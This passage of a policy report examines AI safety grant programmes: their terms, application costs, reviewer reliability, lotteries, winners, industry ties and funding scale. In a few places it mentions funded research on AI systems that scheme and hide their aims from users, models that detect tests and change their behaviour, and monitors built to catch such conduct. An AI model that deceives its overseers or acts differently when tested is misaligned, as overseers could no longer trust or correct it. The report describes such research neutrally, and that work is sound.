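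In the multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants. Recipients avoid the monthly claims but have no guarantee of funding for a second year, which depends partly on progress. A university that must have several years of salary in hand before it advertises a postdoc can ask for more money at the start. Checking the charitable status of an institution outside the United States can take up to 90 days.

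DSIT keeps a good deal of control after the award. It reviews each grant monthly and can change its size or scope. Recipients need the department's approval to change the agreed activities, even if the first experiment fails and makes the second pointless. Either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. The department can also stop paying if an employee of the recipient brings it "into disrepute", a phrase vague enough to worry a researcher who criticises government policy.

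#### Who owns the results and who may publish them

The recipient owns whatever it creates with DSIT's money. The department receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the material in support of other projects, and it can sublicense that right to others. In principle, an AI company could obtain a grantee's software this way without paying the grantee. Schmidt Sciences usually makes no claim on intellectual property, which stays with the researcher's institution unless the grant agreement provides otherwise. But any partner in the multi-agent call may attach its own conditions to the projects it funds, and the partners have not published those conditions.

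DSIT allows researchers to spend grant money on publishing their results. Under its publicity and confidentiality clauses, researchers must acknowledge the department's support and protect its confidential information, but they do not have to submit papers for approval.

Other funders in the coalition may set different terms, and any separate agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or AWS use are not public. Two mathematicians approved by the same panel in the same round could therefore have different freedom to publish if one has a DSIT grant and the other a company's grant. The AI Safety Fund promised to publish the results of its first grants on its website. OpenAI's announcement of the Fast Grants does not cover publication or ownership.

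#### Models, computers and overheads

Money and computing time are easier to get from these programmes than access to models. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing, API credits and expert advice, and multi-agent grants can pay for cloud computing. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" as a benefit for its own staff, but does not include it in its offer to grantees. The AI Safety Fund supports work only on deployed models. A researcher who wants to study a model before its release, or examine the inside of a closed one, will have to negotiate that separately with the company.

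Rules on indirect costs determine how much of a grant reaches the project and how much of its overheads the host must cover itself. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets a host claim no overheads, claim 20% of its labour costs without further paperwork, or calculate its own figure for the institute to review. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs at 10% of the whole award. For a project with £300,000 in salaries and £100,000 in other direct costs, the 20% option gives the host £60,000 and the 10% cap about £44,000. The gap grows if the host can justify a higher figure to UK AISI. A low cap nominally directs more money to research, but the host must still pay for rent, accounts and legal advice, and small organisations have fewer other funds to cover them.

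### What applying costs

UK AISI has published no figures on how long applicants spent on their proposals, so any estimate of the total has to assume them. Suppose an EOI takes three working days and a full proposal takes 15. The Alignment Project's applicants then spent

800 × 3 + 101 × 15 = 3,915 days.

If all 800 had written full proposals, they would have spent 12,000 days. If a day of a researcher's time costs £400, which is also an assumption, the two-stage round cost applicants about £1.6 million, or 6% of the £27 million fund, and a single-stage round would have cost them £4.8 million, or 18%. Applicants who won nothing spent 2,835 of the two-stage round's 3,915 days. These estimates exclude the time of reviewers, Research Sponsors and university finance offices.

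The comparison somewhat overstates the effort saved by the two-stage method, because a short form attracts people who would never have written a long one. A single-stage call with only 261 applicants would have taken them the same 3,915 days, so the EOI saves effort overall only if at least a third of the 800 would have applied anyway. Even if fewer would have, the extra applicants bring ideas that the fund would otherwise have missed, and each of them risks three days instead of 15.

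On these assumptions, applying is worthwhile for applicants, so low odds alone won't keep them away. Entering the round takes five days on average, allowing for the one in eight chance of having to write the full proposal. It gives the applicant a 7.5% chance of about £450,000, worth £34,000 on average.

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model grant applications as a contest. Each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. All applicants do this work, but only the winners get anything in return. A researcher with a better idea needs less work to write a convincing proposal, so the best ideas tend to produce the strongest proposals. The work therefore helps the funder find the best ideas by picking the highest scores.

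The waste comes from competition. If everyone else spends another week polishing, a researcher must do the same to keep her place, and the final ranking hardly changes. She still gains on average as long as

chance of winning × value of the grant to her > cost of the proposal.

A researcher with a one in ten chance of winning a grant worth 300 days of research can sensibly spend up to 30 days on the application. If ten applicants each spend 30 days, they use up the grant's entire value. The loss is normally smaller, because researchers with better ideas than their rivals don't need to spend that long. Gross and Bergstrom found that the wasted effort can still be comparable to the scientific value of the funded research, especially when few applicants can win. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, a round with very few awards can do science more harm than good.

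This result is theoretical, and the size of the loss depends on the assumptions. A failed proposal may still improve the project or win money from another funder. Word limits also reduce wasted effort, since applicants can't gain an advantage by writing an EOI longer than the 1,200 words the form allows. In the Alignment Project, applicants who reached the stage requiring the most work had a 59% chance of success. A single-stage round would have required that work from every applicant, with a less than 8% chance of success.

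AI writing tools may change both how much work applying takes and how much funders learn from proposals. The multi-agent call lets applicants draft proposals with AI if they take responsibility for the contents. This makes applying easier, but in Gross and Bergstrom's model a proposal is informative only because a good one is harder to write without a good idea. If anyone can produce a persuasive 15-page proposal in an afternoon, funders will receive more applications and learn less from each.

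### Would another panel choose the same projects?

All this effort is easier to justify if reviewers can tell which proposals are best. Pier, Brauer and colleagues tested this in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), using 43 reviewers and 25 real cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Several reviewers independently scored each application and listed its strengths and weaknesses. Scores for the same application were no closer to each other than scores for different applications, so an applicant's result depended more on who read the proposal than on what was in it. Reviewers also disagreed about how many weaknesses justified a given score.

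The experiment was a hard test of reviewer agreement because all 25 projects had eventually won funding, some only after the applicants revised them, so the reviewers were ranking good proposals against each other. They would surely have agreed more if some applications had been hopeless. The reviewers also scored the proposals individually, before any discussion. Discussion can correct a careless reading, but it can also let one confident member sway the rest.

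Pier and colleagues' result is therefore most relevant to the Alignment Project's second stage, where the panel compared 101 proposals that had all passed the first stage and had a month of coaching. Mistakes there have limited consequences, however, because the fund could afford most of the list. Two panels that each picked 60 of the 101 at random would still share about 36 winners, whereas two random first-stage shortlists of 101 from 800 applications would share only about 13. The quick reading of 1,200-word summaries thus influenced who won much more than the careful assessment that followed.

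The reviewers did have an easier job in that reading, since a pile of 800 must contain many applications that any competent reviewer would reject. The hard decisions were near the cut-off. If 250 of the EOIs were sound, the reviewers had to turn down 149 sound projects after a week's work, and different reviewers might have turned down different ones.

Alignment also has fewer settled methods than cancer research. One reviewer may think that only mathematical guarantees will work on very capable systems, while another may consider them a distraction from experiments on real models. Their disagreement over a proposal reflects a real dispute in the field, which averaging their scores does not settle. A project that one loves and the other hates will lose to one that both find acceptable. This is a poor outcome for a fund that OpenAI joined to support ideas unlike its own.

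UK AISI could have checked how much the scores depended on chance by having a second group score 80 of the EOIs, chosen at random, without seeing the first scores. At 20 minutes each, this would have taken about 27 hours. The institute could then have published how often the two groups agreed. No funder of the rounds described so far is known to have done this.

### Drawing lots

Gross and Bergstrom suggest partial lotteries as one way to recover the lost effort. Reviewers remove the proposals that fall below a set standard, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. In some versions, the funder accepts the few outstanding proposals directly and draws lots only among those in the middle.

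A draw should lead researchers to put less effort into their applications, because it reduces the reward for polishing them. If 200 EOIs meet the standard and the fund can invite 100, each has a 50% chance of an invitation, however far it exceeds the standard. The selection will be weaker if reviewers could have picked out the best 100, but the fund loses very little if they couldn't, as Pier and colleagues' experiment suggests for proposals of similar quality.

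Lotteries have a further advantage when companies supply the money. A funder choosing among near-equal proposals can drop one that might embarrass it without outsiders noticing, but it cannot do so once the proposal has entered the draw. This protection depends on who sets the standard for entry, because a company that controls it can exclude the proposal beforehand.

The case against choosing grants by random draw is strongest in a small field. If a handful of projects will produce most of the value, as may well be true in AI safety, leaving any of them to chance risks losing much of that value. A draw can also select five nearly identical projects and none on a neglected question, which a panel would have avoided by looking at the whole list. Some proposals could help attackers if the work went wrong, so experts need to scrutinize them whether or not a draw follows. Donors may also be reluctant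 to pay for research that they can't defend as the best on offer.

It is also uncertain whether applicants would work less under a lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand draws lots among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants and found that 63% accepted the method for those grants, but most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. They still had to get past the reviewers to enter the draw, and presumably didn't know what standard their proposals had to meet.

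A draw after the full proposals would have come too late to save the Alignment Project's applicants any work. It would have made more sense among the expressions of interest near the cut-off, where reviewers had the least time and information. The fund could have invited the clearly strong applicants, rejected the clearly weak ones and filled the remaining places by lot from those in between. Applicants who lost the draw would have known that they had met the standard, whereas those rejected in September 2025 did not learn whether they had.

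## Who gets funded

The Frontier Model Forum named all 11 winners of the AI Safety Fund's second round, and OpenAI named all 14 winners of its policy round. The UK AI Security Institute listed the Alignment Project's 60 awards and described three of them at length. Winners of the other rounds are harder to trace. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, names two early grantees of the AI Safety Fund, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights. OpenAI does not seem to have published a full list of its Superalignment Fast Grants, though some universities have announced theirs.

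### Counting the winners

The table counts each award once, under the organisation that leads it. Academic bodies include universities, research institutes and one teaching hospital. Subjects are based on project titles and summaries, except for two AI Safety Fund projects that count as biology because the organisations usually work in that field. Apollo Research counts as a nonprofit because it began as one. The Windfall Trust counts as American, though its project spans several regions. For the Alignment Project, the table covers only six awards: the three that the institute described, two at Stanford and one at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany.

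| Round | Awards counted | Academic | Nonprofit | Company | Countries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, first round (partial) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | US 2 | Biology 2 |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | 11 of 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 | US 8, UK 2, Canada 1 | Biology 4, cybersecurity 3, behaviour of models and agents 4 |
| Alignment Project (partial) | 6 of 60 | 5 | 1 | 0 | US 4, Canada 1, Germany 1 | Machine learning 2, engineering and statistics 2, economics 1, physics and neuroscience 1 |
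| OpenAI policy grants | 14 of 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 | US 8, Belgium 2, Brazil 2, Singapore 1, South Korea 1 | Economy and public services 9, resilience of society 5 |
| OpenAI Fast Grants (partial, two probable) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | US 3, UK 1 | Computer science and engineering 3, unstated 1 |

In the two complete lists, nonprofits won 15 of the 25 grants, academic bodies eight and companies two. American organisations won 16. The partial rows are less reliable, because universities have press offices that announce grants and small nonprofits often have none. The Alignment Project's full list may therefore have a smaller share of academic recipients than the six awards suggest.

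Who wins depends heavily on what the funder asks for. OpenAI asked for policy proposals and mostly funded think tanks, while the AI Safety Fund asked for tests of deployed models and funded several organisations that specialise in testing. Eligibility rules also matter. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation says that companies may join a project in the multi-agent safety call but cannot lead one. That call closed on 8 August 2026 and decisions are due in the autumn, so the table does not include it.

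Only three of OpenAI's 14 policy grants are about safety in the sense of preventing serious harm from AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to recognise an AI system that is improving itself out of control, and whom to alert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will study whether countries can legally share information about AI and biological risks. The Council on Strategic Risks will train national-security professionals in AI safety. The remaining projects cover topics such as tax policy, employment benefits, electricity supply and patient records in Brazilian public hospitals. They may be worth funding, but counting them as safety grants would greatly overstate the total.

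The AI Safety Fund's calls also covered synthetic content (text, images and other media made by AI), but none of the 11 titles on its list mentions it. The fund may have received few good proposals on the topic, or found other proposals more urgent.

### Some of the winners

Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and hides them from its users. Its AI Safety Fund grant pays for "black box" monitors, which look for signs of scheming in an AI agent's outward behaviour and not in the calculations inside it. An outside group can build these monitors without special access to a company's model, which suits the fund because it supports work only on deployed models.

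Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Baltimore, won a grant from the same fund to compare how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. In the simplest version of such a study, researchers give two similar groups the same tasks, let one group use AI, and measure the difference in results. This requires volunteers and realistic tasks more than inside knowledge of AI models, so a university can do it well without a specialist safety group. The company Nemesys Insights is running a similar study alongside a new benchmark.

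The Alignment Project's best-known winner is LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of the work tracks where each piece of web text in the training data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can distinguish facts from opinions and is less likely to copy people's bad habits. Another part uses two components, one to propose hypotheses and one to check them, which communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, and hopes that a checker with no goals of its own will have no reason to deceive anyone. Ordinary language helps only if it reflects how the components reach their conclusions, which is one of the harder things to verify.

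Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. With colleagues, they will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. They will also study "memory design", which has no close equivalent in human institutions. A company could erase an AI system's memory of one honesty test before giving it the next, whereas an employee would remember the first test and know what to expect. The economists can ask when erasing memory makes a system easier to control and how much less useful the system becomes.

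Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford come to alignment from physics and neuroscience. They study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict well which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If the method works on large models, researchers could estimate in advance how likely each kind of solution is and change those probabilities.

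The Stanford team hopes to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. To do so, it must find a measurable property that distinguishes the two, and having a predictable optimiser doesn't provide one. The project will also test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance, which would appeal to any AI developer whether or not it made models safer.

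Two other Stanford projects are closer to standard machine learning. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Ben Van Roy's plan for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads the other project, working with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. A group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen is working on models that detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

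### A partial list for the Fast Grants

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants attracted far more applicants than any other round described here, if a winner's figure is right. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (University of Oxford, 2024) reports an acceptance rate below 2%, or more than 50 applications for every award. The number of awards is unknown, but if OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on grants averaging $250,000, it would have made 40 awards from over 2,000 applications. If the average was $133,000, the size of one grant described below, it would have made about 75 awards from over 3,700 applications.

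This partial list contains two definite winners and two probable ones:

- Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, which announced its Fast Grant in November 2024.
- A researcher at Stanford with the initials RS, who thanks OpenAI for a "Superalignment grant" in the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).
- Probably Chien-Ju Ho of Washington University in St. Louis. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports $133,000 for work on supervising models that are more capable than their human supervisors, one of the main subjects of OpenAI's call.
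- Probably Yu Meng of the University of Virginia. University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems* explains his project with OpenAI's argument that superintelligence could be a decade away, which also appears in the call.

The four identified recipients, out of perhaps 40 to 75, are too few to show what kind of applicant OpenAI preferred. All four are at universities, but nonprofits and individuals could also apply, and their grants would leave fewer public records.

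### Do open calls bring in newcomers?

OpenAI and UK AISI both invited newcomers in their calls. One way to test whether newcomers received any of the money is to look at the winners' earlier work. A newcomer here is a team whose leaders had not made AI safety a main part of their work before the award. The sample is ten projects or organisations, five from each of the two larger funds, chosen because something is known about them and not at random.

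| Fund | Established in AI safety | Newcomers | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Apollo Research, FAR.AI, SecureBio, Nemesys Insights | None | Morgan State |
| Alignment Project | LawZero | Bergemann and Morris; Silverstein and Ganguli | Van Roy; Duchi and colleagues |

The sample shows that newcomers can win, but not how often they do. The UK AI Security Institute picked LawZero, the economists and the Stanford physicists to illustrate the range of its awards, so unusual winners are probably over-represented. Among the AI Safety Fund's winners, established groups are over-represented because their earlier work is the easiest to find. Someone could find out how often newcomers win Alignment Project grants by checking what each of the 60 project leaders had published before July 2025.

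The AI Safety Fund's second round nevertheless went to several insiders. At least two of the 11 winners, SecureBio and Nemesys, had received grants from the fund before. The fund had approached its first grantees directly, and these two then won again in open competition, with a finished project to show the reviewers. Another winner, FAR.AI, is itself a grantmaker. Its page *Grantmaking* describes a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded by $12 million from Open Philanthropy. The programme has considered only people nominated by experts, because FAR.AI had too few staff to assess more. A newcomer with no contacts in the field could not get into such a programme, but could apply to an open call.

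A newcomer to the field may also be continuing earlier work. Silverstein and De Luca had developed their optimiser before the Alignment Project paid to test it for safety purposes. A grant like this may bring a good idea into the field, or it may be an example of the relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy after the 2015 round. Bergemann and Morris seem more clearly to have taken up a new problem, since their project applies economics to questions that arise only with AI systems.

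Lists of winners also miss many of the people who do the work, because funders don't usually name the junior researchers on a project. A grant to an established professor may pay for a doctoral student who has never worked on safety, and a grant to an outsider may pay for a postdoc who has worked on little besides safety. The multi-agent call lets applicants budget for both students and postdocs. If the purpose is to enlarge the field, these junior researchers matter at least as much as the project leaders.

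### From 42 countries to eight

The Alignment Project drew applications from institutions in 42 countries. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the 60 winning projects came from eight countries. If both counts assign projects to countries in the same way, 34 countries had applicants but no winners.

Some narrowing was inevitable, because 60 awards can't cover 42 countries unless the fund spreads them deliberately. A country that sent one application out of 800 had only a 7.5% chance of a grant even if the fund had drawn the winners at random. But chance doesn't easily explain a drop as large as this one. The 34 countries must have sent at least 34 applications between them, and the probability that none of those would win in a random draw is about

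(1 − 60/800)^34 ≈ 7%.

If these countries sent 80 applications, fewer than three each, the probability falls to about 0.2%. Their applications therefore almost certainly did worse than average, unless nearly all of the countries sent only one.

This could have happened without any prejudice among reviewers. Researchers in a country with no alignment groups have fewer colleagues to criticise a draft and a shorter record to cite. Some hosts may have failed the background checks or been unable to spend money for weeks before the British government reimbursed it. Reviewers may also have trusted familiar universities more, which would be a fault in the process. The country totals for the 101 shortlisted proposals would help narrow down the cause. If the 34 countries were already missing from the shortlist, they were eliminated during the quick reading of 1,200-word forms, not by the later panel.

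Restrictions on the coalition's own money may also have affected the result. CIFAR's contribution was only for research in Canada, which improved the odds for Canadian applicants.

The other lists are small, and their geography differs. The AI Safety Fund's 11 winners come from three English-speaking countries. OpenAI's 14 policy grants went to five countries, and six of the grants went outside the United States. OpenAI presented the projects' international spread as a merit, so it may have chosen them partly for that reason. Neither list includes an organisation based in Africa, although the University of Nairobi's *Super alignment Fast Grants* had advertised OpenAI's earlier call to researchers there.

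### Grantees who also test the funders' models

Critics of company grants suspect that the money goes to groups the companies already know, and there is some support for this in the AI Safety Fund's grants. At least two of its 11 latest grantees have done work for OpenAI or Anthropic, which both put money into the fund. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming before their release, and SecureBio tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. It isn't clear whether the companies paid for the tests under contract or only gave access to the models.

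An organisation that tests a developer's unreleased models needs that developer's goodwill to keep doing so. If the developer also helps pay for its research, the organisation has more reason to be careful, because losing that goodwill would put both its access and its funding at risk. Apollo's grant is for monitors that work without special access, so the project is less dependent on any one company, but Apollo still has its other work to protect.

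The ties don't show favouritism by the companies. Few organisations can test a model for scheming or for dangerous biological knowledge, so a developer looking for a tester and a fund looking for a grantee would choose from much the same short list. Judging whether the fund favoured applicants with ties to its donors would require knowing how many unsuccessful applicants also had them. Suppose ten of 100 applicants had worked for the donors. If the fund had drawn its 11 winners at random, two or more would have come from those ten about 30% of the time. Two such winners would be unremarkable in that case, but harder to explain by chance if only two applicants had such ties. The fund has not published a list of unsuccessful applicants. Doing so would be unusual for a grantmaker and unfair to some applicants, but the fund could publish the number with ties to its donors without naming anyone.

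Applicants had to satisfy the fund's conflict-of-interest policy. But the Forum's announcement lists only the winners' names and project titles, so readers can't tell which winners declared a potential conflict or how the fund handled it.

Academics' ties to the industry are usually personal and harder to see. In the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, one author thanks OpenAI and another thanks Google, while others thank Open Philanthropy. A university that appears once in a list of winners may employ dozens of researchers with their own grants, consultancies and former jobs at AI companies. Counting organisations therefore understates how close the winners are to the industry, and it is almost no guide to whether the economists and physicists in the Alignment Project have such ties.

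A grant can also create a tie where none existed. The Council on Strategic Risks will use its OpenAI money partly to connect national-security professionals with the leading AI laboratories, and then publish analysis of how to oversee advanced AI. Its trainees will learn things inside a laboratory that they could not learn outside, but the project will depend on the cooperation of the companies whose oversight it is supposed to examine.

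## How large the rounds are and how long they last

Since October 2023, companies and their partners have announced grant rounds worth about $73 million, with sterling converted at the rate OpenAI used for its gift to the Alignment Project. The total is $66 million without OpenAI's policy and teen grants, which are only partly about preventing serious harm from AI systems.

| Round | Total announced | Company share | Size of awards | Number of awards | Cash or credits |
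|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10m | Unpublished | Second round averaged over $450,000 | 11 in the second round, at least 2 in the first | Cash |
| OpenAI Fast Grants, 2023 | $10m | Unpublished; Eric Schmidt paid part | $100,000 to $2m; students $150,000 | Unpublished, perhaps 40 to 75 | Cash |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27m (about $36m) | £5.6m from OpenAI, up to £5m in AWS credits, others unpublished | £50,000 to £1m | 60 at first, later "over 60" | Both |
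| OpenAI policy grants, 2026 | Up to $2m | All | Average about $71,000 in cash | 14 | Half cash, up to half credits |
| Multi-agent safety call, 2026 | Up to $10m | Unpublished | Up to $1m, in two tiers | Due autumn 2026 | Cash |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Unpublished | All | Up to $50,000 | Unpublished | Credits |
| OpenAI teen grants, 2026 | $5m | All | Up to $1m | Due November 2026 | Cash |

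Companies' published contributions make up about $21 million of the $73 million, and nearly a third of that is the AWS credits. The real company share is higher, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all paid into the AI Safety Fund, but it could still be well under half. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed, without giving a source, that Schmidt's side had paid for at least half of the Fast Grants programme.

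### Why the figures don't add up neatly

Funders may pay out some of an announced sum years later or never. The AI Safety Fund announced more than $10 million in October 2023 and still had some of it left after two rounds. The department pays the Alignment Project's government grants monthly in arrears and can reduce them while they are running. OpenAI has never published how much of the $10 million for its Fast Grants it awarded.

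Joint funds are easy to count more than once because each partner announces the same money. The Alignment Project's £27 million already includes OpenAI's $7.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer that grant and also appears in the project's list of funders, so a reader could count the same $7.5 million three times. Crediting each of the multi-agent call's four partners with the full $10 million, and adding OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project's total, would overstate the combined funding by $37.5 million.

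Credits are harder to value. Companies count them at list price, the amount a customer would pay, but what they cost the company is roughly

face value × share used × (cost of providing the service ÷ list price).

If a service costs 40 cents to run for every dollar charged, and grantees use three-quarters of their credits, $1 million in promised credits costs the company $300,000. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's policy round would cost it $1.3 million rather than $2 million. The saving disappears if the company's computers are fully booked, because each credit used then displaces a paying customer. Credits are worth their list price to a researcher only if she would otherwise have bought the same service. A team that needs a statistician more than computing time would prefer a smaller sum in cash.

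### Is the £27 million available or awarded?

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called the Alignment Project's £27 million the "total funding available", but on the project's website AISI now says that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

The later wording is probably right, and the two wordings are compatible if the fund committed all its money. An average of £450,000 for each of 60 projects is within the published range of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI also intended its contribution for the round then under way. The fund had trouble opening another round that summer, as would be expected if it had committed everything.

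The £27 million is therefore best treated as the total awarded, some of which may not have been paid yet. Projects can last up to two years, so many will still be drawing on their grants in 2027. The total may also include credits and venture capital, which investors hope to get back. A list of each project's award, with cash, credits and investment shown separately, would make clear what the total includes.

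### Beside philanthropy

In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made a single grant larger than all of these rounds combined. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before to work on alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety.

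Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the group needs, so the headline figure should be read as cautiously as the companies' totals. The base alone is about one and a half times the $73 million. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the grant to other researchers.

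The comparison shows how much one donor can commit to safety research and how quickly, since Resolution had its answer six weeks after the first conversation. Company rounds may still matter to the people who apply to them. Resolution's grant pays for one organisation's staff and computers, so a mathematician in Toronto who wants to keep her university post can't apply for it. Resolution didn't announce how many years the money must last, so an annual comparison isn't possible.

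Philanthropic open calls are a closer match. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months through its *Request for Proposals* in technical AI safety, which closed in April 2025. That is slightly more than the whole Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy offered to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call also allows larger awards than the company rounds. An AI-generated summary of it, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, describes one tier of up to $1 million, which is the multi-agent call's maximum, and another of $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects of one to three years. The summary gives no total, so it is unclear whether the call is larger overall than the company rounds.

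These calls also depend partly on companies. Schmidt Sciences offers grantees API credits with frontier model providers, and it also helps fund several of the rounds in the table. Adding the philanthropic and industry totals together would therefore count some money twice.

### Beside the companies' own money

Spread over three years, $73 million is about $24 million a year. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other capital projects, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have revenues in the tens of billions. By comparison, $24 million is 0.024% of $100 billion.

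At that ratio, affordability can't explain the size of the rounds. But the ratio doesn't show whether they are too small, because data centres earn money for years after they are built, revenue isn't profit, and the ratio falls whenever a company builds more, even if its grants stay the same. A useful target would depend on how many good projects go unfunded, and the Alignment Project's 41 rejected finalists would be a better starting point than any company's capital budget. The most informative comparison would be with each company's spending on internal safety research, but outsiders have no reliable figures for that.

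Anthropic's other promises are a fairer comparison because they also offer money to outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for trials and evaluations of public policies that Anthropic considers promising. It committed another $150 million to a fellowship programme that, according to 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic*, will place 1,000 trained fellows in nonprofits to help them use AI. The economic fund alone is nearly three times the total of all seven rounds, so a company that wants to fund outside research on a large scale can evidently do so.

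### Paying for people

Companies also pay researchers directly through fellowships and other temporary positions, which differ from grants in length, pay and choice of research problem.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing and access | Choice of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | API credits, no internal systems | Within OpenAI's priority areas |
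| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month, mostly public tools | Mentors pitch ideas; fellows choose and shape one |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata | Frontier models and a computing budget | Anthropic's researchers outline the problems |

*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the programme as a pilot. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts AI safety groups. Constellation's own fellowship, Astra, pays a stipend of $8,400 a month and provides about $15,000 a month for computing on empirical projects. Anthropic's fellows get about the same for computing but roughly twice the pay, judging by the weekly stipend listed in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

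Anthropic's programme has grown quickly. The company planned a six-month pilot with 10 to 15 fellows. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic's latest call, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. The programme is therefore a way to recruit staff as well as support research, although Anthropic adds that many others went to work on safety elsewhere.

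The Residency is for people much further into their careers, such as professors and technical founders, who want to move into AI full-time. They need no background in machine learning. At the rates Anthropic advertises in *Anthropic Residency*, a six-month place pays $175,000 to $250,000. That would be a sizeable research grant for a small team.

At current terms, Anthropic spends about $65,000 on a four-month fellow's stipend and $60,000 on computing. If all 200 fellows had cost that much, the company would have spent about $25 million on them, more than the $21 million of company grant money with a published figure. The estimate is rough, since earlier cohorts had different terms and the companies' undisclosed shares of joint funds could make the grant total larger than the fellowship total. But it suggests that Anthropic, at least, now spends more on paid places than on project grants.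 The company has contributed to two of the rounds in the table and runs none of them.

In 2026 OpenAI started its fellowship and also paid for policy projects, teen research and part of the Alignment Project. Google DeepMind launched a call for projects the same year. Companies have therefore added fellowships while continuing to fund projects, and only Anthropic seems to have shifted its emphasis from projects to fellowships.

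Some fellowships have little to do with safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems alongside those in safety and security. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers philosophers, lawyers and economists $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of evaluating and improving Claude in their fields. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that a parallel programme for scientists began with a pilot of more than 20 people, whose datasets now inform Claude's training. Such work is product development, even though it is called a fellowship, and a count of "fellows funded by AI companies" should leave it out.

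The average Alignment Project grant would pay for about five Anthropic fellows. The fellows would get closer supervision from people who build frontier models, and some would get a job. As a grant, the same money could keep a university research group together for a year or two, working on a question the group had chosen.

### Rounds that don't come back

None of the three largest programmes that have made awards has become a regular one. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team behind the Fast Grants, and it doesn't appear to have held a second round. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) cites a New Yorker investigation that found the company had also dissolved its AGI-readiness team, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI.

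OpenAI seems to have honoured the first, since Oxford's engineers announced their award that November, months after the team had gone. Still, grantees lost the people inside OpenAI who had the most reason to read their results. One of them, Jan Leike, is credited on OpenAI's announcement of the Fast Grants and now recommends the fellows programme in Anthropic's advertisements. A copy of OpenAI's call on the listing site Grantable gives a term of one to two years, so a grant awarded in 2024 would have run out by the end of 2026 unless OpenAI extended it.

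The AI Safety Fund has only part of its money left to spend, and the Frontier Model Forum has not announced that its members will add more.

The Alignment Project's change of plan for its summer round was the most awkward for researchers, because UK AISI had given them a date. Groups that had spent the spring preparing applications had to look for other funding. The government may still continue to fund research without the coalition, through UK AISI's other academic grants.

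Anthropic's four-month fellowship, by contrast, takes applications on a rolling basis and runs several cohorts a year. A young researcher who misses one cohort can apply for the next, so the fellowship is easier to plan around than the two-year grants.

### Students and staff

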